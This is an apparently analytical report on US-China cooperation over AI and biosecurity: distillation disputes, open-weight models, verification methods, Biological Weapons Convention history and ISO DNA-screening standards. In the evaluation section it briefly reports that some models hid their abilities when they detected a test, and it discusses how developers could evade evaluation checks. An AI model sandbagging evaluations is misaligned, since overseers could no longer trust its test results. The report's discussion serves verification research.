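Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, many of them through fraudulent accounts. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. Kratsios then said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. Bessent warned that sanctions would be "on the table", as would the Entity List, a trade blacklist that could cut a company off from American chips, software and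 cloud services. Moonshot attributed K3's performance to its own changes to the model's design. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

The American government widened the accusation on 8 September, less than two weeks before the first AI talks. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and says the Chinese government likely knew.

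The commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique and that calling it an attack when Chinese companies use it is a double standard. It had said in July that many American companies used Chinese models in the same way. Chen and Li also object that the advisory gave no evidence.

Anthropic's count is the most specific public evidence, although the company has a commercial interest in the matter. The count makes some copying likely but does not show how much it contributed to K3. Moonshot would have had little time to copy from Fable 5, because Anthropic released that model in June and withdrew it within days, and K3 was out before the end of July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in K3's development, but they can hardly explain the whole model. Earlier Claude models were available for longer. Moonshot may well have both copied answers and improved its design.

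This dispute hinders common safety standards, whichever side is right. According to the advisory, Chinese companies reach American models through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which get around geographic limits and make users hard to trace. A terrorist who wanted help with a pathogen could hide in the same way. Both governments therefore have a reason to close these proxies, but Beijing would be closing a route its own companies allegedly depend on.

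Precautions against copying can also obstruct safety research. The advisory lists extracting a model's written reasoning among the more advanced copying tactics. A company can prevent this by hiding the reasoning, but outside testers often want to read it to see whether a model recognised a dangerous request. Chinese experts cited by Chen and Li warn more generally that political mistrust could damage safety evaluation.

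Sanctions on companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek would also make it harder to establish a common rule on releasing powerful models. Any such rule would need these companies' cooperation, and American researchers would be wary of working with a blacklisted company.

### Why open weights are so hard to discuss

Managed access stops working once a model's weights are public, because the developer can no longer see or refuse requests. Controls can still apply earlier, when the developer chooses the training data and decides whether to publish, or later, when a user orders DNA. A common standard for the models themselves would therefore have to apply before release.

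China's open releases also limit what American safeguards can achieve. An American company can check the identity of everyone who wants help with advanced virology, but the checks lose most of their value if a comparable model is free to download. Washington would have a genuine safety reason to ask Chinese companies to limit such releases.

Beijing has good reasons to be suspicious of such a request. Almost all of China's models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander explain that Chinese developers chose openness to spread their models widely at home and abroad. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, so a general limit on open release would barely affect them but would take away their Chinese competitors' main advantage. Chen and Li report that in early September four of the five most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models,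 were Chinese. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but the figure suggests how much Chinese companies could lose.

The United States would be asking China for restraint that it has not required at home, which makes the request even harder to justify. It places no restrictions on its own open-weight models, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 credited them with "geostrategic value". Meanwhile, the US government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models such as K3, according to the Washington Examiner. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked the government not to cut off their access, according to Chen and Li.

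MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that Washington should not use the talks to press China to abandon open models, but that experts could usefully work together on making such models safer. Nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that survive retraining, so both countries would gain from finding out how. This is good advice for the first meetings, but it does not address models that are already too dangerous to publish.

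A narrower limit might avoid much of the conflict. The RAND study described earlier rated only 13 of 57 leading biological tools of high concern. Withholding such tools would do little harm to Chinese companies, whose business depends on general models. The conflict would be harder to avoid if a general model like K3 gave help with biology that was of equally high concern, because Moonshot could then lose its main product to a safety rule.

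### Rival coalitions and Taiwan

Each country is also building international groups without the other. Pax Silica, an American-led coalition launched in December 2025, aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to join. Xiao notes that some people in Washington see China's new world AI organisation as a response to Pax Silica. MacCarthy and Schonander report that governments at a recent G7 meeting also discussed an American-led coalition to shape AI rules.

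Pax Silica is about supply chains, so members could still screen DNA orders by the same rules as China. But membership could come to signal loyalty. If a safety standard first appears inside one coalition, governments outside it may reject the standard because of its sponsor. Joining does not guarantee favourable treatment either. In November, Washington included Singapore, a member, on its list of five risky destinations for chips.

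The dispute over Taiwan could interrupt the AI talks. China regards the island as its territory, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales there. Harding reports that a package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion was still under White House review in September 2026, and that Trump has called arms sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China. If Trump approves the package, Beijing could suspend the AI talks as well. If he holds it back, critics in Congress may suspect that he traded Taiwan's security for good relations with China, and become more skeptical of any other agreement he makes with Beijing.

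An incident channel should be able to stay open during a dispute, because governments need warnings most when relations are bad. Neither the United States nor China has promised to keep it open at such times.

### Bans on each other's products

In October 2026 the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry condemned the order as discriminatory, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (People's Daily, 2026). Xiao also mentions American limits on imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

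The good reasons a government has for keeping a rival's software out of its tax offices may not apply to research. The National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are civilian agencies, so the order could keep their scientists from using a Chinese protein model even if it runs entirely on American computers. The order's effect depends heavily on whether it has an exception for testing, because a government cannot assess the dangers of a rival's model without running it.

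The two governments also have no agreed way to settle technical claims like the one about Claude. An outside laboratory that both trusted could examine the alleged backdoor and publish its findings. Without one, each government sees the other's security warnings as trade policy, and could dismiss a genuine warning about a dangerous biology model for the same reason.

### Do talks help China?

American critics of the dialogue argue that China will use it to gain time or technology. Harding warns that a stable relationship could constrain Washington while Chinese pressure continues. If China needs two or three years to overcome its chip shortage, a calm period without new US restrictions would be very valuable to it. Harding also doubts that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce would change Chinese behaviour, and wants the president to reject any deal that weakens chip controls. Critics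 worry about technology because shared safety methods can also strengthen a rival's army.

Former American officials have replied that the talks give Washington information. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, said they are a way to learn where China is going with AI and what has failed there. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

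The events of 2026 do not support the argument about time very well. Washington restricted remote access to chips two months after the first AI talks, and Congress moved towards a sales ban soon after the Shenzhen summit. American officials said Trump would not raise one awkward subject at the summit, a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive and a Singapore company that they suspect of passing chips to China (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). But that is a much smaller concession than leaving a loophole open.

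The argument about technology depends on what officials share. Advice on checking DNA customers gives away far less than a detailed method for controlling agents. Harding's point about unverifiable guardrails is the strongest of the three, but it applies mainly to promises about the two states' own conduct. Washington would benefit from Chinese suppliers refusing a terrorist's order even if it did not trust Beijing's motives.

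Chu's reply also has a weakness. Chinese officials can read it too, and if they expect visitors to look for vulnerabilities, they will tell them very little. Talks are easier to justify to both sides if each learns how the other tests for a shared danger, such as AI assistance with pathogens, without learning much about the other's defences.

Members of both American parties are pressing for a hard line. Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and other Senate Democrats held a news conference about Trump's dealings with Xi as the state visit began, amid a debate over export controls that Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that in June a Democrat and a Republican in the House had introduced a bill to let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.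 A president who agreed to limits on American models could expect opposition from both parties.

Public criticism in China is mostly directed at Washington. In Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute in Beijing, attributes the sanctions threats to American anxiety about China's progress. Chen and Li quote Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, as saying in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", a remark Chinese sceptics can hold against him. Xiao, who supports the talks, also criticises Beijing. She writes that it has asked for serious technical discussion without publicly setting out its own agenda, which has left Washington to shape many of the proposed subjects.

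## Could compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

Outsiders can already check compliance with some rules on scientific AI without learning much else. They can order DNA from a supplier to see whether it screens orders, or download an open-weight model and test it. Unreleased models are harder to check because most of the methods that would protect a developer's secrets are unfinished. All of these checks could miss a small biological model that someone trains in private.

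### What can an outsider see?

The table covers the points where standards could apply. The last column shows what inspectors would learn besides whether people were following the rule.

| Point | What an outsider could observe | What could stay hidden | What an inspection would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public databases and their access rules | Private copies and unpublished measurements | Research plans |
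| Model testing | Published results; any model that is free to download | Unreleased models and unfavourable results | Training methods and the model's best abilities |
| Managed access | Whether a tool turns away a stranger | Exceptions for favoured users | Customers' names and projects |
| DNA orders | Whether a supplier ships a test order | Sales to insiders; DNA from benchtop printers | Customer lists and drugs in development |
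| Experiments | Published papers and some equipment purchases | Work that nobody logs | Most of what the laboratory does |
| Publication | Papers, code and models online | Private sharing | Unpublished results |
| Incidents | Failures that affect outsiders | Failures that only the developer noticed | Weaknesses in the developer's security |

DNA orders and publications are the easiest to check from abroad, because the evidence is a parcel or a file. Laboratory logs are much harder to check. Bloomfield and colleagues describe logs with cryptographic signatures, which show whether anyone has changed an entry. But a signature can't show that a scientist recorded every experiment, and a log detailed enough to help an inspector would reveal most of the laboratory's work.

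Training a frontier model is hard to hide. It usually takes many thousands of advanced chips, whose sales leave records, and the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A rival can therefore find the site without sending an inspector, but photographs don't show what the chips are computing.

Biological models may need few chips and little power. Evo 2 was trained on about 2,000 H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each, so the training run needed about 1.4 megawatts, or perhaps twice that with servers and cooling. A commercial data centre could run such a job alongside its ordinary customers' work. Retraining an existing model can take far less computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a detailed study of checking methods, covers rules on large-scale AI, so most biological tools fall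 outside its scope.

Bloomfield and colleagues would control the most hazardous data rather than computing, because computing is so widely available. The data, and the parameters of any model trained on it, would stay inside secure computing environments. An inspector could check who had entered these environments and which programs they had run without seeing any of the data.

They also suggest hiding watermarks in datasets so officials could trace a leak. Watermarks don't yet reliably survive editing or laboratory work, and the researchers want versions that are hard to plant as false evidence. This matters a great deal between rivals because a third party could use a forged watermark to make one government accuse the other.

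### Test orders for DNA suppliers

Test orders are the simplest way to find out whether a supplier screens. A joint scheme might work like this:

1. The two governments agree which sequences suppliers should stop, and which harmless fragments of them testers may order.
2. Each government authorises tests on its own territory without warning the suppliers.
3. Testers order the fragments under invented customer names.
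4. They record whether each supplier ships the order, asks questions or refuses.
5. They send the results to the supplier's own regulator, which makes the supplier close any gap.

The testers learn only what an ordinary customer would, so the method exposes hardly any secrets. But the test must be repeated. If a supplier wrongly ships one dangerous order in five, it has about an 11% chance of passing ten independent tests and about a 1% chance of passing twenty.

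Researchers have shown that the method works. In a test published in 2024, an MIT team working with the FBI ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In a 2025 study of redesigned proteins, Wittmann's team tested screening software without ordering DNA. After revisions by its makers, the updated software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Testing the software is cheaper and safer than placing orders, but it doesn't show whether a supplier's staff act on a warning.

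The remaining difficulties are mostly political. A supplier might screen foreign customers more strictly than local ones, so testers would need local buyers, and the host government would have to allow them. That government could also tip off its suppliers. Benchtop printers need a different test, in which someone obtains a machine and tries to make it print a forbidden sequence. No country appears to have an arrangement yet to test another's suppliers.

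### The same evaluation on both sides

Suppose the two governments want to know whether new frontier models help a novice produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Their experts agree on a set of questions, a scoring method and the score at which a developer must restrict access. Each country's testers then put the questions to that country's models within its own borders, with the models' safeguards off. The two sides exchange only the scores.

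*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that developers could report their own evaluation results within a year, but that such reports provide "very little confidence" on their own. A developer could submit a weaker version of its model, or train the model to answer the agreed questions badly, so governments would have little reason to believe each other's reports.

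Part of the solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The processor calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, first for the model being tested and later for the model customers use. If the two hashes match, the developer released the same model it tested, and the inspector has learned nothing about how the model works.

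*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in June 2025, rates this as moderately feasible and one to four years away, or between mid-2026 and mid-2029. The technology was then close to ready for ordinary use, but it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough or the method would need new ones.

A similar environment could keep the questions secret from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of tests that protect both sides' information. Bloomfield and colleagues are more cautious about using sealed hardware for biological data. Few academic researchers have the equipment, and hiding data throughout a research project may be impossible. A test is probably easier to protect, because it is much shorter and the only result anyone needs is a score.

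A matching hash also doesn't prove that the test measured the model's full ability. As TC260 noted in its 2026 framework, some models have hidden their abilities when they detected a test. Testers can look for this by briefly retraining the model to see whether its score jumps, but this requires far deeper access than a rival is likely to give them.

Open-weight models avoid nearly all of these problems, because testers in either country can run whatever questions they like without revealing them. But by then the model is public. Only tests before release could prevent harm, and those need the developer's cooperation.

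### Checking computing records

A rule might require every developer to declare training runs above a certain size. To check the declarations without taking a copy of the model, the two countries could proceed as follows:

1. Each declares its large data centres and the number of AI chips in them.
2. Devices attached to the chips log how much computing each job uses, and regularly store a hash of the model in training.
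3. The developer declares the purpose of each large job.
4. An inspector picks short stretches of the job at random. A sealed machine that both sides trust repeats those stretches and compares the resulting hashes with the stored ones.
5. The machine reports only whether they match.

The inspector would learn where the chips are and how busy they are, but never see the parameters or training data. A small sample is useful because it is chosen at random. If a developer had falsified a tenth of the record, an inspector who checked 20 stretches would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one false entry.

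In practice, chips working in parallel often produce tiny numerical differences, so a rerun may end with a different hash even if no one cheated. Engineers would have to either remove these differences or decide how large a difference to accept, and a cheat could try to hide within that margin.

This is the furthest from use of the three methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of checks, ranging from security features in chips to whistle-blower programmes, so that a government could rely on the others if one failed. It describes sealed processors as promising. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact about a computation without revealing the data, still required enormous amounts of extra computation in early 2025 and did not hide the model's architecture. Bucknall and colleagues note that the hardware would also have to resist physical tampering,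 and say work on it is at an early stage.

Who builds the sealed machine also matters. American companies design many of the best AI chips, and Chinese officials might distrust a security feature built into one, much as some Pakistani officials feared that American nuclear locks would contain a hidden off switch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes proposals to place chips in tamper-resistant enclosures and monitor their network connections. Both sides might more easily accept devices like these, which are separate from the chips, because Chinese and American engineers could examine the same design and each take some of the devices apart.

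None of this would find an undeclared data centre. Chip sales and satellite pictures provide a second check for large sites, but not for a biological model that trains on a few dozen chips. A declaration threshold low enough to include such a model would cover much of the ordinary computing in both countries.

### Which safety work could rivals share?

Engineers from the two countries would have to develop many of these methods together, which carries its own risks. Bucknall and colleagues consider four: cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage. The table shows how they rate each risk in four areas of technical AI safety.

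| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals sensitive information | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
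| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, is riskier because a partner could use it for other purposes. Verification research also rates as low-risk, but a partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues would manage this risk by developing the design in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

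The researchers conclude that verification methods and protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation, without ruling out the other two areas. The ratings are their own judgements, and they do not claim to cover every risk or area. The ratings also leave out benefits. A protocol can be safe to share because it is too vague to change anyone's behaviour, which is a fair criticism of the Tianjin Guidelines. The low risk rating for verification applies only to research into the methods, and letting a rival's inspectors use them on a real model would be much riskier.

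Biological testing is among the hardest cases in the table to check without exposing secrets. A good set of questions about producing a virus shows which steps experts consider difficult, and the correct answers are even more dangerous to share. Evaluators also share techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own. Even the scores could guide someone trying to build a harmful model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That is sensible for a first project, but it leaves out the danger a biological standard is meant to address.

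The two governments could share the test procedure but keep the questions secret. They could agree on how many experts write the test, how to score answers and what result requires a safeguard. In joint exercises, they could use harmless stand-ins, as the trial by Hong and colleagues did with a virus used in gene therapy.

The United States and China could also compare their secret tests without exchanging them. Each side would test the same ten open-weight models with its own questions and publish the ranking. If the rankings agreed, each side would have some reason to trust the other's test on models it could not examine itself. If they disagreed, experts could discuss why in general terms. This would not stop a government from lying about an unreleased model, but it would show whether both sides were trying to measure the same thing.

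### Why verification of the bioweapons ban failed

Governments have tried to agree on inspections for dual-use biology. From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add verification, which the convention had always lacked. By spring 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biological defence programmes and certain laboratories, accept short visits to those sites, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

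On 25 July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not save it. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined violator, who could hide illegal work in a legitimate laboratory, and that they would expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. It also said the protocol could weaken export controls. American drug companies had opposed routine visits as well. Many allied governments still wanted a protocol because even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier, but the negotiators worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed.

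The American objections are compatible because visits can be too weak to find a hidden weapons programme and still intrusive enough to reveal a vaccine company's methods. In terms of the theory described earlier, any monitoring that would work was more than Washington would accept. The Soviet Union had already shown how well civilian work could conceal a weapons programme.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists now believe true verification may be impossible because the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, describes calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". These doubts are a serious objection to any treaty that depends on finding secret state programmes, but they have much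 less force against a rule for commercial DNA suppliers, which have to deal with strangers to stay in business.

### The working group in 2026

The convention's members set up a working group in 2022 to consider seven topics, including compliance and verification. Its chair hoped members would adopt a final report in December 2025, but they could not agree on one and continued in 2026, with week-long sessions in February, August and December. One proposal in the draft report would create another group to develop specific verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones.

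By the second day of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). These provisional agreements lapse if delegates cannot agree on the whole report, and any member can block it. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in earlier sessions. Delegates still disagreed about what the proposed verification group should discuss and whether its results could be binding. American delegates also questioned the words "legally-binding".

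The United States and China also disagreed about the Tianjin Guidelines, which experts from both countries had helped to write. The American delegation proposed deleting the draft report's reference to them, although the State Department had supported the guidelines project five years earlier. China said the report must at least "acknowledge" them. If the two governments cannot agree to mention voluntary principles in a report, they are unlikely to accept each other's inspectors in laboratories soon.

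Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have also long disagreed about export restrictions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some members want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse transfers that might help a weapons programme. The same disagreement would probably arise over managed access to biological AI.

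The working group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider its recommendations in 2027. Even if everything goes well, members will have a forum for discussing verification but still no inspectors.

### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 Trump surprised diplomats by telling the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had resisted binding verification since 2001, so even a vague promise seemed important. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel urged the convention's members to treat the speech as a political opportunity and not get stuck on its technical details, but by early December he was warning that the opportunity might be lost because the United States had not followed up.

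The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article by a long-time observer of the convention, reports that the United States submitted no working paper to the December meetings. At a lunchtime event the United States held in Geneva on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said AI might flag worrying research, improve DNA screening and help governments fill out their voluntary annual declarations. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. According to the article, the other American speakers hardly mentioned verification, and the delegation avoided an audience member's questions about how to test such a system and maintain confidence in it.

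Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification system that the convention's members have not agreed to. AI could still be useful for the more modest task of helping them collect and compare information. For example, a system might compare a country's declarations with its scientists' papers and its equipment purchases. All this information could come from public or voluntary sources, so no inspector would need to enter a laboratory. The system would list laboratories that looked suspicious, and governments would then have to decide how to respond.

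### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose such a system checks 1,000 laboratories, five of which are breaking a rule. It catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the other laboratories. The table shows the average result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Following the rule | 49.75 | 945.25 | 995 |
| Total | 54.25 | 945.75 | 1,000 |

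The system flags about 54 laboratories, but only about 8% of them are violators (4.5 out of 54.25). Violations are so rare that a small error rate among the 995 innocent laboratories produces far more alarms than a high detection rate among the five guilty ones.

If Washington publicly accused all 54, about 50 of the accusations would be wrong. Beijing could invite journalists to a few harmless vaccine laboratories and use the mistakes to discredit the whole list, including the four or five correct accusations, which would help any real violator. Beijing could also conclude that Washington was using the system to harass Chinese science.

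Catching more violators would barely raise the share of flagged laboratories that are guilty, which would be only 9% even if the system found all five. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to about 47%. A system for rivals should therefore prioritize avoiding false alarms, even if it misses some guilty laboratories.

Another option is to check the flagged laboratories again. If the second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, about 62% of the laboratories that failed both would be violators. But errors are often related. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses for good medical reasons may look suspicious in its purchases, its papers and its DNA orders, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as an interview with the scientists.

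The sensible response to a single alarm is to ask the other government privately to explain the work, and to make an accusation only if the explanation fails and further evidence points the same way. This gives a guilty laboratory time to destroy evidence, and slow detection makes cheating more attractive. That may be acceptable for a rule about commercial suppliers or university laboratories, because the host government usually wants to find the violator too, but if the host government is itself the violator, a private question warns it.

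If half of the 1,000 laboratories were breaking the rule, about 95% of those flagged would be guilty. A flag is therefore stronger evidence in a group already under suspicion, though rivals may disagree about which groups those are. Test orders for DNA largely avoid the problem, because a tester who receives a forbidden sequence in the post does not have to infer a violation from a pattern of purchases.

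## Which institutions could carry common standards without a treaty?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the most suitable host for common rules on DNA screening. Both countries vote in it, and it already has a standard on synthetic DNA that began as a Chinese proposal. Standards for AI models have no equally suitable host. Government institutes that test these models have formed an international network, but China is not in it, and the forums that include both countries have mostly produced general statements.

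### How ISO writes a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. The American member, ANSI, is a private non-profit, while the Chinese member is a government agency. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, works in much the same way, and the two share a committee on AI.

An ISO standard starts with a proposal to the committee for that field. If enough members accept it, a working group of experts drafts the text and revises it in response to comments. National bodies then vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's active members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Committees plan for projects to take 18 to 48 months, according to *ISO: Standards Development Process*, an online guide.

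Getting a proposal approved can be the hardest step in setting a standard. BGI, a Chinese genomics company, says one of its proposals to another ISO committee went through more than a dozen rounds of votes and written objections before work could begin. An expert who had sent 130 comments then joined the group that wrote the standard.

No country has a veto at ISO, whereas a single government can block a text in the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention, but ISO standards are voluntary.

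### What ISO 20688-2 asks of DNA suppliers

ISO published its standard on gene synthesis, ISO 20688-2, in March 2024. According to BGI (2024), the company's research arm and China's National Institute of Metrology led the work. The two had already worked together on a Chinese national standard for synthetic genes. Chinese experts then took a proposal to ISO's biotechnology committee, which spent nearly five years revising it. BGI has an interest in stressing its own role. ISO published the standard even though the United States had put BGI's research arm on the Entity List a year earlier, in March 2023.

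Most of the document concerns product quality, such as purity and yield. The biosecurity rules depend heavily on two verbs. In ISO's *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 2* (2024), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. The screening clause, which Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, reproduces in full, works like this:

1. A supplier *should* compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences, checking anything longer than 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) or following regional guidelines.
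2. If it finds a match, it *shall* either investigate further or reject the order.
3. If it decides to make DNA from a pathogen or toxin, it *shall* follow guidelines on legitimate use. Evidence might include the customer's institution or publications.
4. For a regulated pathogen or toxin, it *shall* get a written description of the intended use and, whenever possible, verify it.
5. It is advised to keep records of such orders for at least eight years.

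The strict duties therefore do not apply until a supplier's screening has found something. Because screening itself is only recommended, a company that never screens can say it has broken no requirement.

The standard covers double-stranded DNA but not RNA, and it sets no rules for benchtop printers. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (2025), a slide presentation by Sophie Peresson of the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, describes the screening part as an overview with "few details".

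One missing detail is a workable definition of danger. Read literally, ISO's definition of a "sequence of concern" includes the gene for insulin, because it covers any sequence of at least 50 base pairs that either encodes a biological function or adds to toxicity or the ability to cause disease.

*Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) tried to settle which sequences are of concern by comparing how four screening programs handled about 1.1 million examples. The programs agreed on whether to flag 80.5% of all sequences, but only 52.8% of those from controlled pathogens and toxins. Most of the rest were genes too poorly understood to judge. Specialists then wrote rules for the disputed cases, which cut the number of disputes by 44.3% for controlled viruses and 10.7% overall.

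A common standard needs this kind of detail. But no author lists a Chinese institution, and the tests start from the control lists of the Australia Group, 42 countries that coordinate their export controls. China is not a member. ISO's Chinese-led text uses those lists in an example of how to rank risks, so Chinese experts have already accepted them as a reference, but accepting somebody else's ruling on each disputed gene would be harder.

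In June 2026 ISO received a proposal for a more detailed text, *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 3* (2026). It would cover RNA, benchtop printers, orders split between suppliers, and outside checks on whether screening works, but would not create legal duties or a binding list of sequences. Even if members approved the project today and chose the fastest track, ISO would publish it around mid-2028.

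### How a voluntary standard gains force

Britain published ISO 20688-2 as a national standard in the same month as ISO, according to DIN Media's catalogue entry, *Biotechnology. Nucleic acid synthesis* (2024). Publication makes the standard available to British companies but does not oblige them to use it. In its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), the British government's DSIT says only that it welcomes such standards. Neither the United States nor China appears to have made the ISO text compulsory.

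Nobody knows how many suppliers follow it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers publicly show that they screen at all. However, the 36 companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with its own screening rules, hold about 80% of the market, according to Berman, and include GenScript, which has its headquarters in China. Membership does not guarantee effective screening. In the MIT team's test, 12 of the 13 members that received orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus shipped them.

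Purchasing rules are the quickest way to enforce a standard. On 5 November 2026 the United States issued the overdue replacement for its screening framework. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"), reports that federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA and benchtop printers from government-approved suppliers that screen. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Berman cites an estimate that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds, so most large suppliers will find the policy hard to ignore.

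In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI asks Congress to cover the remaining customers by law. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in Wang's article that the policy applies only to new printers, while many older ones are already in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which must run the scheme, has not received enough money for it.

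The American policy and the ISO standard led by Chinese institutes both start screening at about 50 base pairs, a threshold the two governments never had to negotiate. The British guidance and the industry group's latest rules use the same threshold. In 2023, before ISO published its standard, American guidance recommended moving to 50, so the ISO threshold may well have come from there.

Legislators can also write a standard into law. Berman notes that governments often do this in technical fields because they lack the expertise to write their own rules. A bill in New Zealand would let the regulator adopt international screening standards and make violations a crime. World Trade Organization rules encourage this, since members are generally supposed to base technical regulations on international standards. A country that required ISO 20688-2 would find it easier to answer a complaint that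 it was protecting its own suppliers.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) recommends aligning American screening rules with ISO's to extend their reach abroad. This would matter for China because a supplier in Shenzhen could more easily defend following an international standard than an American one. The effect depends on whether NIST will approve Chinese suppliers, because if it rejected them all on security grounds, they would have no American sales to protect by following the rules.

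Insurance is the least developed route. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, and passing its safety tests became, in practice, a condition for selling electrical goods. Insurers could similarly charge DNA suppliers more if they did not screen orders, especially if courts treated the ISO standard as the measure of reasonable care. No insurer appears to have done so publicly. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been no claims for an epidemic that began with a DNA order.

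### Do technical bodies avoid politics?

Engineers can sometimes agree on standards when diplomats can't agree on a treaty, as the history of ISO 20688-2 suggests. But states also compete inside standards bodies. In 2006 members of ISO and IEC rejected a Chinese method of securing wireless networks in favour of one that American companies used. China's standards agency accused the rival method's sponsor, a US-based engineering association, of unfair tactics.

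Distrust over standards can also arise between allies. The NSA spent several years asking ISO to adopt two encryption methods it had designed. Experts from allied countries, including Germany and Japan, suspected that the agency was promoting them because it knew how to break them, and ISO dropped the proposal in 2018.

Trade disputes can also disrupt standards committees. After the United States blacklisted the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, some American engineers stopped contributing to committees where Huawei was present, because explaining a technology there might count as an illegal export. The US government changed its rules the next year, after realising that the engineers' withdrawal was giving Huawei more influence over standards.

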